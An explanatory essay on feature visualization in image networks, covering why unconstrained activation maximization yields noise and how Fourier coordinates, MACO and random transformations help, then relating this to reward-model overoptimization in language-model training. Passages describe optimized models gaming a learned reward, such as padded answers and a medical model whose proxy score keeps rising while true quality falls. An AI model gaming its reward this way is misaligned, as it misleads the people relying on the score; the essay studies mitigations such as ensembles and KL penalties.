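# What feature visualization teaches about choosing search spaces that resist proxy gaming

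## Why maximizing a learned score produces noise

Feature visualization is a way to study what one part of a trained neural network detects, by having a computer construct an input that makes that part respond as strongly as possible. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, networks that take in a photograph's pixels and return a probability for each label on a fixed list ("school bus", "bell pepper"). The method gives recognizable pictures only when researchers restrict the search in some way. An unrestricted search returns images that produce a strong response but look like static to a person. People who train AI systems to score well with an automatic judge run into a related failure, in which the score rises but the quality it was supposed to track does not. Image networks are convenient for studying that failure because anyone can see when the output has gone wrong.

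The optimization behind the method goes by the name of activation maximization. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, credit the idea to Erhan, Bengio and others. Let x be an image, written as a long list of numbers (one for each color value of each pixel), and let f(x) be the response of the part under study. The search looks for the x that makes f(x) largest, and it proceeds in small steps:

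xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ε · ∂f(xₜ)/∂xₜ

The derivative on the right is the gradient, which gives the rate at which f would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. Each step moves all pixels a little in the direction that raises f, and researchers choose the step size ε by trial. The search starts from random noise and stops after a set number of steps or at a chosen activation. Training a network uses the same kind of derivative to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes.

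The part of the network under study, called the unit, can be one of several kinds. A channel is one detector applied at every position in the image, and a neuron is that detector at a single position. At the output, the network computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) got better-looking images by maximizing a logit than by maximizing a probability. The usual explanation is that the easiest way to raise a label's probability is often to suppress the evidence for other labels, which adds no evidence for the label of interest. Olah et al. also note that softmax may simply be harder to optimize through.

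A simpler alternative is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and keep those that excite the unit most. Nguyen and colleagues note that every unit must be tested on the whole collection, that the most informative image may not be in it, and that the top photographs are hard to summarize in one description. The photographs also don't show which part of the image excites the unit. If a picture of a bird on a branch does so, either the bird or the branch may be responsible. Synthesis helps most with this last problem, because an optimizer that starts from noise adds whatever raises the score, and an irrelevant branch would not raise it. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (Szokalski and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports an example from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. The photographs that most excited one learned feature had no object or texture in common. The synthesized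 images showed strokes running from top left to bottom right, and the photographs turned out to share that diagonal composition.

### What an unrestricted search finds

Olah and colleagues studied GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs. When they optimized an image to activate a unit in the network, with no other constraint, the image filled with high-frequency patterns, meaning brightness and color that flip over distances of a pixel or two. The unit responded strongly to these patterns, which do not occur in real images. Carefully tuning the step size did not remove them. After long optimization, some of what the unit detects in real images tended to appear too, but the noise dominated. Nguyen and colleagues show the same outcome for another classifier, CaffeNet, which gives the label "bell pepper" to an optimized image that no person would call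 a bell pepper.

The problem also occurs in newer networks. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports high-frequency artifacts when the search maximizes a direction in a network's activations instead of a single unit. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared searches in Stable Diffusion that started from random noise with searches that started from a plausible image. The searches that started from random noise collapsed into noise for all six raw channels and all six learned features tested.

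The measurements also show that the optimizer succeeded in raising activations. One raw channel, which normally ranges between 3 and 5, reached 14.3, and another, which normally ranges between 2.5 and 3.5, reached 11.7, but their images were muddled or, in some conditions, plain noise. The feature for diagonal composition reached 10.6, against an ordinary maximum of 3 to 4, and its images were clear. An activation far above the normal range therefore does not show whether a visualization is good. To judge that, someone has to look at the image or check it against something other than the score.

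If the ascent starts from a real photograph instead of noise, a change too small for people to notice can switch the network's answer, for instance from "school bus" to "ostrich". Researchers usually reserve the term "adversarial example" for these altered photographs and call the images grown from noise "fooling" or "rubbish" examples. Here, "adversarial input" covers both and means an input optimized so that the network's response differs from a person's judgment.

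### Where the noise comes from

The noise comes partly from how image networks shrink their input. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and takes a weighted sum at each position. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, which halves the resolution. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which the image is a 16×16 grid of ones, the kernel is 2×2 with weights 1, 1 in its top row and 1, −1 in its bottom row, and the score is the sum of all the outputs. At stride 2, each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight, so in every 2×2 block three pixels receive a gradient of +1 and the fourth receives −1, which gives the gradient a regular grid pattern even though the image is blank.

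Ten ascent steps of size 0.1 raise three pixels in each block from 1 to 2 and lower the fourth to 0. Each block's score rises from 2 to 6, so the total triples. If the finished image is then shifted sideways by one pixel, wrapping around at the edge, each block scores 2 again. The entire gain disappears because it depended on how the pattern lined up with the stride.

Real networks stack many such layers. In *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) point out that when the gradient passes backward through a convolution, each value is spread over a square of positions, and these squares can overlap. If the stride does not divide the kernel size, they overlap unevenly. With a kernel of width 3 and a stride of 2, some positions receive twice as many contributions as their neighbors in one dimension and four times as many in two. They attribute a less regular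 kind of noise to max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block and so passes the gradient only to that value's position.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) later tested this account on ResNet50, a standard classifier. The high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step, even in an untrained copy of the network, so some of the noise does not come from what the network has learned. Average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, produced much less high-frequency content. The early layers of Stable Diffusion also fit this account. The gradient has only a few layers to cross there, and Szokalski and Modrzejewski got clear patterns without the full set of constraints.

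Olah and colleagues called strided convolutions and pooling "an important part" of the explanation and wrote that they did not fully understand the rest. Checkerboards in the gradient help explain the search's initial direction, but not why images so unlike any photograph score so well.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric answer in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They took the set of all images that a classifier gives a certain label with more than 90 percent confidence, and estimated how many independent directions that set extends in. For a standard classifier of tiny color images, each made of 3,072 numbers, the estimate was about 3,060. By the same measure, real photographs of any one class varied in only about 10 directions. A second estimator gave at least 500 for the confident set and about 20 for the photographs. If the confident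 set fills nearly the whole space of images, then some part of it lies close to any starting point, and an ascent that starts from noise reaches a high score before it produces anything like a cat.

The figure of 3,060 may partly reflect how the samples were made. Each ascent started from random noise, which varies in every direction, and a short ascent would leave most of that variation in place. But the shortness of the ascent is itself an important part of the result. In a separate measurement, the distance from random noise to the confident region shrank toward zero in the networks whose regions had the highest dimension.

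Perhaps the most telling evidence comes from an experiment with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a text. Ordinary photographs score about 0.3 against a plain description of their content, and white noise scores about 0.25. Gradient ascent found images that scored at least 0.6, and all of them looked like noise. It reached equally high scores when the description was a string of random letters. The full-size test used a vision transformer version of CLIP, which lacks the long stack of pooling layers found in older networks, so pooling is unlikely to be the whole cause of the noise.

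Another view is that the noise is partly signal. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, a 2024 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, summarizes an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, who trained a model only on adversarially altered images, each labeled with the wrong answer its alteration induced. For example, a bicycle altered to register as a bird was labeled "bird". The model still did well on normal test photographs. Fine patterns that people overlook must therefore carry real information about the class, which a network can learn. On this view, an unreadable image may accurately show part of what a unit responds to. The two accounts are compatible, and neither gives much reason to expect ordinary training to remove the noise.

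### From no restriction to real photographs

Researchers get readable images by restricting the search, and Olah and colleagues arrange these restrictions on a spectrum. At one end, the search is unrestricted and finds adversarial inputs. A mild restriction is to penalize high frequencies. The search then maximizes f(x) − λR(x), where R(x) adds up the differences between neighboring pixels and λ sets the weight of the penalty. This suppresses noise, but it also suppresses real edges, which contain high frequencies too. A somewhat stronger restriction requires the image to still excite the unit after small random shifts and rotations. A learned prior, which is a model of what natural images look like, is stronger still and keeps the search near such images. At the other end, the search can only choose among existing photographs.

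The free search depends only on the network, but its results are unreadable and have little to do with how the network behaves in use. Strong restrictions give realistic images but bring back the bird on the branch, because a model of natural images tends to supply a branch whenever it draws a bird. A learned prior thus makes it hard to tell which parts of the picture came from the network under study. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls regularization, the general name for such restrictions, a "pre-interpretation" because the image already describes the unit in terms of natural images before anyone looks at it. This is true of every point on the spectrum except the free search, which produces nothing a person could interpret.

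### Reward models have the same form

A proxy is the measurable score that a search maximizes, and the target is what the proxy is meant to stand for. In feature visualization, the proxy is a unit's activation and the target is the pattern that the unit detects in ordinary images. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy without producing more of the target, as with the bell pepper made of static.

A reward model is a network that stands in for human judges, usually of a language model's answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard method. People see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and training assumes that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50 percent, and if A scores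 2 points higher, it is about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The weights then stay fixed while a second round of training changes the language model so that its answers score higher.

Optimizing against a reward model has the same structure as activation maximization. A function is learned from one set of inputs, and a search that maximizes it can then move outside that set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, calls the resulting loss of accuracy the reward-model generalization gap, the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training answers and on the answers the optimized system produces. If people in the training data tended to prefer longer answers, the reward model may learn to reward length, and optimization then produces padded answers.

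A network that is highly accurate on ordinary inputs can still make errors that a search can find. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* recounts an experiment by Gilmer and colleagues, who trained a network to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lay on. The network made no errors on 10 million random samples, but its decision boundary still crossed the spheres in places, so a search could find points it misclassified.

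Proxy and target diverge in recent training runs. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score against a written list of grading criteria, and a separate "gold" score represented the target. On medical questions, both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent. The proxy then kept rising to 72 percent while the gold score fell, leaving the model worse at step 600 than at step 240.

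The analogy is limited because pixel ascent usually starts from noise and edits the input directly, whereas reward optimization starts with a model that already writes fluent text and changes its weights. Gaming therefore probably looks different in the two cases, and a padded answer is much harder to spot than an image of static.

### Four places to intervene

A designer can change the coordinates in which such a search moves. Steps taken in spatial frequencies instead of pixels follow a different path up the same objective. A designer can also change how the search scores candidates. In the 16×16 example, averaging the score over random shifts would have removed most of the gain. Finally, a designer can restrict the set or distribution of candidates, for instance to images that a generator trained on photographs can produce, or to answers that the language model would have been fairly likely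 to give before optimization.

The remaining component is the scorer. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras et al., 2019) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training gives each training image the small perturbation that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to classify the perturbed image correctly. Without regularization, ascent on the standard network produced meaningless images that often still resembled the starting point. The same ascent on the adversarially trained network produced recognizable features, which stayed the same across different starting images and matched the test photographs that activated the unit most.

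This is strong evidence that the scorer is at fault as well as the search, but adversarial training only partly fixes the scorer. Salvatore and colleagues examined 18 classifiers of varying robustness, most of them adversarially trained. The more robust ones had smaller confident regions, but even the best classifier's regions extended in about 250 directions, when about 10 are enough for photographs. Only the most robust networks produced recognizable samples, and only for a few classes, such as horse, dog and deer. A network that withstood attack on 43 percent of test images produced no recognizable samples.

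Adversarial training has a further drawback for interpretability, because retraining a network replaces the one the researcher wanted to study. Replacing a reward model is fine, since nobody needs to preserve a particular one, but there adversarial training has a different problem. It needs a rule for which changes leave the correct answer unchanged. For photographs, allowing only small pixel changes works well enough. As a commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* objected, no such rule is available for judging how good an arbitrary situation is, and asking people to judge every case would be slow and expensive.

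## Changing the coordinates of the search

A change of coordinates keeps the network and its score the same. The optimizer adjusts a different set of numbers, and a fixed formula turns them into pixels before they reach the network. Olah and colleagues found that this made their images look much better and develop faster, while tuning the step size had not removed the noise.

### From coefficients to pixels

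Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own direction and spacing. The Fourier transform computes how much of each wave the image contains. Broad waves make up shading and large shapes, and narrow waves make up edges and fine texture. In photographs the broad waves are much stronger, because neighboring pixels usually have similar colors, but a search over pixels doesn't take this into account.

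In *Feature Visualization*, the optimizer adjusts a list z of Fourier coefficients, one for each wave. Each coefficient is multiplied by a weight, which is larger for broad waves than for narrow ones because broad waves have more energy in photographs. This makes a one-unit change in any coefficient about equally ordinary. The inverse Fourier transform then adds the weighted waves into a grid of values. Fourier coefficients can be scaled separately like this because they are uncorrelated whenever the correlation between two pixels depends only on their distance and direction from each other.

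Colors need separate treatment because the Fourier transform removes correlations between positions but not between red, green and blue. Olah and colleagues measured how the three colors vary together in the training photographs and recorded this in a 3×3 matrix C. They computed its Cholesky factor, a triangular matrix L for which LLᵀ = C. Multiplying three uncorrelated numbers by L produces color values that vary together as they do in the photographs. For example, for two colors with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, L has the rows (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.44).

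Finally, a sigmoid function maps every value into the range from 0 to 1, which valid pixels require. The documentation of Lucent, a PyTorch version of the group's software, describes this step. The network then scores the finished image. Backpropagation uses the chain rule to carry the derivative of the score back through the pixels to the coefficients, and the optimizer updates the coefficients.

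The group made the images in the 2017 article by running 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each coordinate, at a learning rate of 0.05. They also shifted, rotated and rescaled the image at every step, so the published pictures do not isolate the effect of the coordinates.

The same coordinates help with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another by optimizing an image against a network's activations. Style transfer had worked well almost exclusively with the VGG family of networks. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* (2018) reports that scaled Fourier coefficients gave good results with a network that had otherwise produced unappealing ones. The article suggests that most modern networks do worse because checkerboard patterns in their gradients make the image harder to optimize.

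### How the step changes direction

Without the sigmoid, the map from coefficients to pixels is linear. It has the form x = Sz, where the matrix S combines the wave weights, the inverse Fourier transform and the color factor. Let g be the pixel gradient ∂f/∂x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to z is Sᵀg, so a step of size ε changes z by εSᵀg. The image then changes by

Δx = S(εSᵀg) = ε SSᵀg

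A pixel search would have changed the image by εg. Changing coordinates therefore has the same effect as multiplying the pixel gradient by SSᵀ, an operation called preconditioning. Since S turns unrelated numbers into values that vary as they do in photographs, SSᵀ approximates the covariance matrix of photographs. In the two-color example, a gradient of (1, 0) would raise only the first color, but preconditioning turns it into (1, 0.9), which raises both.

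A two-pixel image shows how decorrelation reduces the share of noise in a step. The image can change along a sum direction, where both pixels brighten together, or a difference direction, where one brightens as the other darkens. Suppose that photographs have a spread of 10 along the sum and 1 along the difference, and that the gradient has components (1, 3) in these directions. The plain step follows (1, 3), which brightens the first pixel and darkens the second. In the decorrelated step, S scales the two directions by 10 and 1, so SSᵀ scales them by 100 and 1. The step then follows (100, 3), which brightens both pixels, the first only about 6 percent more than the second.

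The score rises along both steps because their dot products with the gradient, 1·1 + 3·3 = 10 and 100·1 + 3·3 = 109, are positive. The maxima are also the same in both sets of coordinates because S is invertible. Each image corresponds to exactly one z and keeps its score, so if no small change can improve an image in one set of coordinates, none can in the other.

The sigmoid and Adam complicate this analysis. The sigmoid's slope shrinks near black and white, so the matrix that multiplies the gradient differs from image to image. Adam's first step moves every coordinate by about the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. In the decorrelated coordinates, the two-pixel step therefore follows (10, 1) instead of (100, 3) and is still smooth. In pixel coordinates, the step is pure contrast because Adam brightens one pixel and darkens the other by the same amount.

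### Penalties, preconditioners and constraints

Researchers have several ways of suppressing high frequencies, and it is easy to confuse them. The two-pixel image can separate them. Let s be its sum component and d its difference component, and let the score be

f(s, d) = −½(s − 1)² − ½(d − 3)²

The score has a single peak at (1, 3), and its gradient at (0, 0) is also (1, 3), the value used above. A preconditioned search from (0, 0) with ε = 0.01 reaches (1, 0.03) after one step, where the image looks smooth. Each later step moves the difference d 1 percent of the remaining distance to 3. It reaches 1.5 at step 69 and 2.98 at step 500, so the search ends at the same high-contrast image a pixel search would find.

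A penalty on roughness changes the objective, while a hard constraint removes candidates. If the designer subtracts ½d² from the score, the peak moves to (1, 1.5), and a longer search stays there. If the designer instead limits d to at most 1, the best remaining image is (1, 1), and no optimizer can find a higher-scoring one.

The usual roughness penalty, total variation, penalizes differences between neighboring pixels. Blurring the image at every step is also a penalty. It shrinks high-frequency waves more than low-frequency ones, as would a penalty on their squared coefficients with a weight that grew with frequency. Blurring also weakens real edges, so some researchers use a bilateral filter, which preserves edges and does slightly better.

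Some practitioners blurred the gradient instead of the image. This only slows the entry of high frequencies into the image, and nothing removes them afterward. Olah and colleagues recognized the technique as preconditioning and doubted that it should count as regularization, because high frequencies can still form if the gradient keeps adding them. Their code shows the difference between preconditioning and regularization. In a notebook for Lucid, the software library behind the article, total variation and blurring are separately weighted terms added to the objective, while decorrelation is a setting of the function that produces the image and leaves the objective unchanged.

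A parametrization is a hard constraint if it cannot produce every image. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives the example of a small network that takes a pixel's position and returns its color. The optimizer adjusts the small network's weights, and neighboring pixels must share some of their color. The resulting images resemble paintings made with beams of light. Their quality depends heavily on how many layers the small network has and which functions it uses, so part of what a viewer sees comes from the constraint rather than the unit.

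### Fixing the strength of every wave

The 2017 method works less well on later networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) used it to visualize all 1,000 ImageNet classes of a vision transformer and averaged the strength of each frequency over the results. The images had far more energy in high frequencies than photographs do. The researchers saw no such excess in older networks such as VGG. They write that in very deep models, high frequencies "eventually come through", no matter how many random transformations the search includes.

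Their alternative, MACO, is a hard constraint. A Fourier coefficient is a complex number, reⁱᵠ, whose magnitude r gives the strength of the wave and whose phase φ determines where its crests fall. MACO sets each magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and optimizes only the phases, which halves the number of free values. The idea comes from experiments in which people recognized objects mainly by phase. The search runs for 256 steps and applies two random transformations, cropping and added noise.

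Fel and colleagues compared 500 images per method on each of three networks. They measured how far the images were from real photographs of the same class in the network's intermediate layers. For the vision transformer, this distance was 1,097 with MACO, 1,817 with the Fourier method and 1,920 with pixels. The gain was smaller on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a whole set of images with a set of photographs. MACO scored 242, the Fourier method 258 and pixels 269, where lower is better. The clearest difference was in how well the images transferred to six other classifiers. When the images came from ResNetV2, the other classifiers assigned the intended label to 82–97 percent of MACO's images, but only 20–64 percent of the Fourier method's.

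They also ran a study with 174 people. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a square, and participants picked the copy that a given class unit responded to more strongly. Those who had seen MACO images had about 2.5 times the odds of choosing correctly as those who had seen no visualization. The odds were about twice those of the no-visualization group when a mask faded out the parts of the MACO images that the search had changed least. The Fourier images gave no statistically significant benefit. All the units stood for named classes, such as broccoli or llama, so the study did not test whether MACO helps with units inside the network, which have no predefined names.

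It is less clear that the constraint itself deserves the credit. In a separate experiment on a transformer called FlexiViT, Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one after another:

| Method | Distance to class photographs | FID | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 572 | 211 | 5.1 |
| MACO without mask, crops or noise | 707 | 325 | 11.7 |
| Fourier with transformations | 673 | 259 | 3.2 |
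| Fourier without transformations | 736 | 313 | 12.4 |

Without the random transformations, the constraint was hardly better than the preconditioner, and its FID was slightly worse. Removing the transformations also at least roughly doubled MACO's logit, so the less natural images scored higher. The constraint probably helps so little without them because photographs contain fine detail. Natural magnitudes therefore leave enough energy at high frequencies for the search to build an adversarial pattern by shifting phases.

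Later tests were less favorable to MACO. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) proposed a rival method that matches the statistics of real photographs, and compared it with MACO and the Fourier method on five networks. They measured how often the visualized network gave an image the intended label, and how often CLIP did.

| Network | Own label, MACO | Own label, Fourier | CLIP label, MACO | CLIP label, Fourier |
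|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29% | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| ConvNeXt | 66% | 60% | 7% | 3% |
| DenseNet121 | 9% | 16% | 9% | 5% |
| ViT-L-16 | 44% | 25% | 4% | 2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 25% | 17% | 18% | 10% |

MACO usually did better, but the Fourier method had the better FID on three of the five networks. CLIP correctly labeled 65 to 71 percent of real photographs, far more than it did of either method's images. The network itself assigned the target label at low rates even though the search had maximized that label's logit, because raising one logit does not keep the others low. Görgün and colleagues observed that the images contained irrelevant features that led the network to other labels. These results are hard to reconcile with the transfer rates of 82 percent and more that Fel and colleagues reported. The two studies used different networks and image sizes (224 versus 512 pixels across),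 which suggests that MACO is sensitive to its settings.

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a search that starts from a real photograph and exaggerates whatever in it excites a given unit. On GoogLeNet, searching in pixel coordinates again produced adversarial noise, while the Fourier method and MACO both made meaningful changes. The researchers chose the Fourier method because MACO's images were slightly noisier and lower in contrast, and they found MACO "over-constrained" for this purpose. Because MACO fixes the magnitude of each wave, it cannot remove a fine wave that does not help excite the unit. It also cannot strengthen one, which may matter for a unit that detects regular stripes. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may need to depart from the natural spectrum, for instance to expose a spurious feature.

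### Acceleration or selection

Olah and colleagues left open whether their preconditioner only speeds up the search or also affects which local optimum it reaches. If it only speeds up the search, a pixel search run for long enough would arrive at the same image. It could affect the optimum because stretching the coordinates changes the shape of each optimum's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there.

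"Feature Visualization" reports that the search kept improving as the number of steps increased exponentially, so it had not converged and was only moving very slowly. That suggests the preconditioner speeds up the search. But with all other restrictions turned off, the preconditioner also seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns, which the paper presents as a sign that it affects which result the search finds.

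The second observation is weaker evidence than it looks. The preconditioned two-pixel search also shows reduced contrast for hundreds of steps, although its score has only one peak and there is no other peak to select. A preconditioner that merely delayed the noise would produce the same result in any run of limited length.

The Lucid tutorial has a little evidence that decorrelated coordinates speed up the search. After 512 steps on the same channel, the score was 809 in pixel coordinates and 1,191 in decorrelated ones. These are single runs, but they show that the better coordinates don't have to work by weakening the search.

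Selection certainly occurs in simpler problems. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* considers an optimizer that adjusts two numbers, x and y, to minimize (x² − 1)² + (y² − 1)². Each number can end at 1 or −1, so there are four solutions. The parametrization adds a shared number c to both, so that x = u + c and y = v + c, and the optimizer adjusts u, v and c instead. For a given gradient, x + y then changes three times as fast as before, while x − y changes at the same rate. Starting from x = 0.6 and y = −0.1, ordinary gradient descent with small steps ends at (1, −1), because each number goes to the nearer minimum. With the shared number, y crosses zero and the search ends at (1, 1).

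Selection can also be permanent if the best solutions form a continuous line. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (2026) gives an example that minimizes (w₁ + 2w₂)², starting from (1, 1). The loss is zero everywhere on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 0. Ordinary gradient descent moves along (1, 2) and stops at (0.4, −0.2). If the coordinates are stretched by 10 and 1, as in the two-pixel image, it moves along (100, 2) and stops near (−1.88, 0.94). Both solutions have zero loss, so further steps would change neither. The paper itself uses a preconditioner that divides each component of the gradient by one plus that component's size. With this preconditioner, changing only the step size changed the end point, although the loss reached zero every time.

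*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) treats this more generally for linear models. When a problem has many global optima, the algorithm, or even one of its settings, can determine which one the search reaches. Ordinary gradient descent on a least-squares problem with fewer equations than unknowns finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. According to *When Does Preconditioning Help or Hurt Generalization?* (2020), this property does not always explain which solution gradient descent reaches.

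The score being maximized probably determines which of these cases feature visualization resembles. A class probability cannot exceed 1, and Salvatore and colleagues found that the images a standard classifier labels with high confidence fill nearly the whole space. A search that stops at high confidence therefore has a vast number of acceptable end points, and the one it reaches depends on its path. A logit or a channel's activation has no such limit, and for these scores the slow, endless improvement that Olah and colleagues saw suggests that the preconditioner mostly delays proxy gaming.

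One could test whether the preconditioner only delays noise by finishing a search in Fourier coordinates and then continuing it in pixels. If so, noise would appear. If the search had reached a true local optimum, the image would stay the same, since both sets of coordinates have the same optima. Noise seems more likely for ordinary networks, given how close adversarial inputs lie to ordinary photographs.

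### Longer and stronger searches

Protection that depends on the search's path can fail when the path changes. In the two-pixel image, extra steps are enough to make it fail, because the contrast eventually reaches its full value. Fel and colleagues measured an excess of high frequencies in a vision transformer, which may be the same effect at full scale, although a deeper network's gradient could also push harder toward noise from the start.

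A stronger optimizer may not need the extra steps. Newton's method uses the matrix H of second derivatives to choose both the direction and the length of its step. In pixel coordinates the step is −H⁻¹g. In the coordinates z the second derivatives become SᵀHS, and the image changes by −S(SᵀHS)⁻¹Sᵀg, which simplifies to −H⁻¹g. The preconditioner therefore has no effect, and the two-pixel search reaches the high-contrast peak in one step. Newton's method is impractical for a full-size image network, but Adam also partly cancels the preconditioner, since it turned the step (100, 3) into (10, 1).

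Early stopping protects a search in the same way. It would have prevented the later decline of the medical model in *Rubric Dropout*, but nothing in the objective would have kept the model at its peak. Anyone who relies on a preconditioner or early stopping has to recheck the results whenever the optimizer, number of steps or network changes.

A penalty still works when the search runs longer, but a steeper score can overpower it. If the two-pixel score rewarded contrast ten times as strongly, d would rise to about 2.7 under the penalty that had held it at 1.5. A hard constraint holds in both cases, but it helps only if it excludes the right candidates. MACO's constraint excludes every image with an unnatural spectrum, yet without random crops and noise the search still found images with high logits that bore little resemblance to photographs, as measured by the networks used to evaluate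 them.

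## Scoring candidates under random transformations

Another remedy is to score an image on whether it still excites the unit after small random shifts, rotations and changes of size. Researchers call this transformation robustness. A bell pepper is still a bell pepper after moving three pixels to the left, so a pattern that loses its effect when it moves probably depends on an accident of the network's layout.

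If T is a random transformation, the search maximizes the average of f(T(x)) over the possible values of T, instead of f(x). Computing the full average at every step would be slow, so the optimizer draws one transformation per step, scores the transformed image, and backpropagates the gradient through the transformation to the original image. Each step's gradient is noisy, but the noise largely averages out over hundreds of steps.

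*Feature Visualization* gives the sequence behind its 2017 images, which ran in this order at every step:

1. Pad the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges.
2. Shift it by up to 16 pixels.
3. Rescale it by a factor of 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again, by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

According to the article, even small transformations are very effective for images, especially together with a method that acts on high frequencies in general.

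### Why averaging suppresses noise

In the earlier example of a 16×16 image of ones, ascent tripled the score by building a grid pattern, and a one-pixel shift erased the gain. If the search instead averages the score over shifts of zero or one pixel in each direction, each pixel is multiplied by all four kernel weights equally often, so its gradient is (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5. Ten steps of size 0.1 then brighten every pixel from 1 to 1.5. This raises the score by only 50%, but the gain remains under any shift because the image is still uniform.

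The same reasoning covers any score that is linear in the image, meaning a weighted sum of its pixels. Shifting the image has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so averaging over shifts blurs the weights. If the weights form a wave that repeats every P pixels, averaging over the 17 whole-pixel shifts from −8 to 8 multiplies the wave by

sin(17π/P) / (17 sin(π/P))

For stripes with a period of 2 pixels, this factor is 1/17, or about 0.06. Nine of the shifts leave the stripes as they were and eight swap light and dark, so all but one of the 17 cancel out. For a wave with a period of 64 pixels, the factor is 0.89, because a shift of 8 pixels is only an eighth of the period. Averaging makes the broad wave about 15 times stronger relative to the stripes.

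The 2017 sequence shifts the image twice, and the factors for independent shifts multiply. If all whole-pixel shifts are equally likely, the two shifts together leave about 0.2% of the stripes and 55% of the broad wave. Rotation and rescaling make it even harder for a fine pattern to stay aligned, because they move different parts of the image by different amounts. A 5-degree rotation leaves the center in place but moves a point 100 pixels away by about 9 pixels.

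With a linear score, a search that averages the score over random shifts takes the same steps as one that blurs its gradient, which is a form of preconditioning. With a nonlinear score, the two methods differ because averaging changes which images score highest. An image that scores 10 in one position and 0 in the other 16 averages about 0.6, so it ranks below an image that scores 1 in every position, however long the search runs.

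Averaging over shifts can also fail when the score is nonlinear. Suppose the score is the square of the response to stripes that repeat every two pixels. A one-pixel shift changes the response from 1 to −1, but the square is still 1, so averaging doesn't lower the score. Image networks can behave similarly, because a channel applies the same detector at every position and pooling discards some of the information about where it responded. If the detector responds to a fine texture wherever it occurs, shifting the image won't suppress that texture.

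Averaging removes errors that differ between transformed copies, but not errors that all the copies share. This may be why Fel and colleagues found that high frequencies eventually appeared in very deep models despite the transformations. Engstrom and colleagues applied random shifts and rotations to VGG16, which they considered the best of the modern standard networks for visualization. The images improved but were still much harder to recognize than those from an adversarially trained network.

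### Several reward models instead of several copies

Harmless changes are harder to define for a written answer than for an image, which can simply be shifted by three pixels. Designers can instead keep the answer fixed and vary the scorer, by training several reward models and combining their scores. Such an ensemble can guide an image generator as well as a language model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three rules for combining the scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance.

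Suppose five reward models give one answer the scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and all give another answer 1.5. The mean ranks the first answer higher, 2 to 1.5, because of a single high score that may be an error. The minimum ranks the second higher, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting λ times the variance from the mean also ranks the second higher. With λ = 0.5, the first answer's variance of 4 lowers its total to 0, while the second stays at 1.5 because its scores don't vary.

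Coste and colleagues tested the rules on five small reward models, each with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. All five came from the same pretrained model and used the same training data, differing only in random seed. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human judges, labeling the training pairs and measuring the final results. In one condition, the researchers flipped 25 percent of the labels to imitate disagreement among real annotators.

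One of the two optimization methods was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With n as high as 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30 percent above the single-model average, and about 75 percent above it when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, however, using the mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, with the gold score peaking and then falling. Using the minimum score or penalizing variance prevented this.

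The other method was proximal policy optimization (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that changes the language model's weights. With PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a small penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from where it was before optimization, eliminated the rest. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final gold score.

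Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion with human preference data. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, again changing the seed, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretrained model with ensembles built from several.

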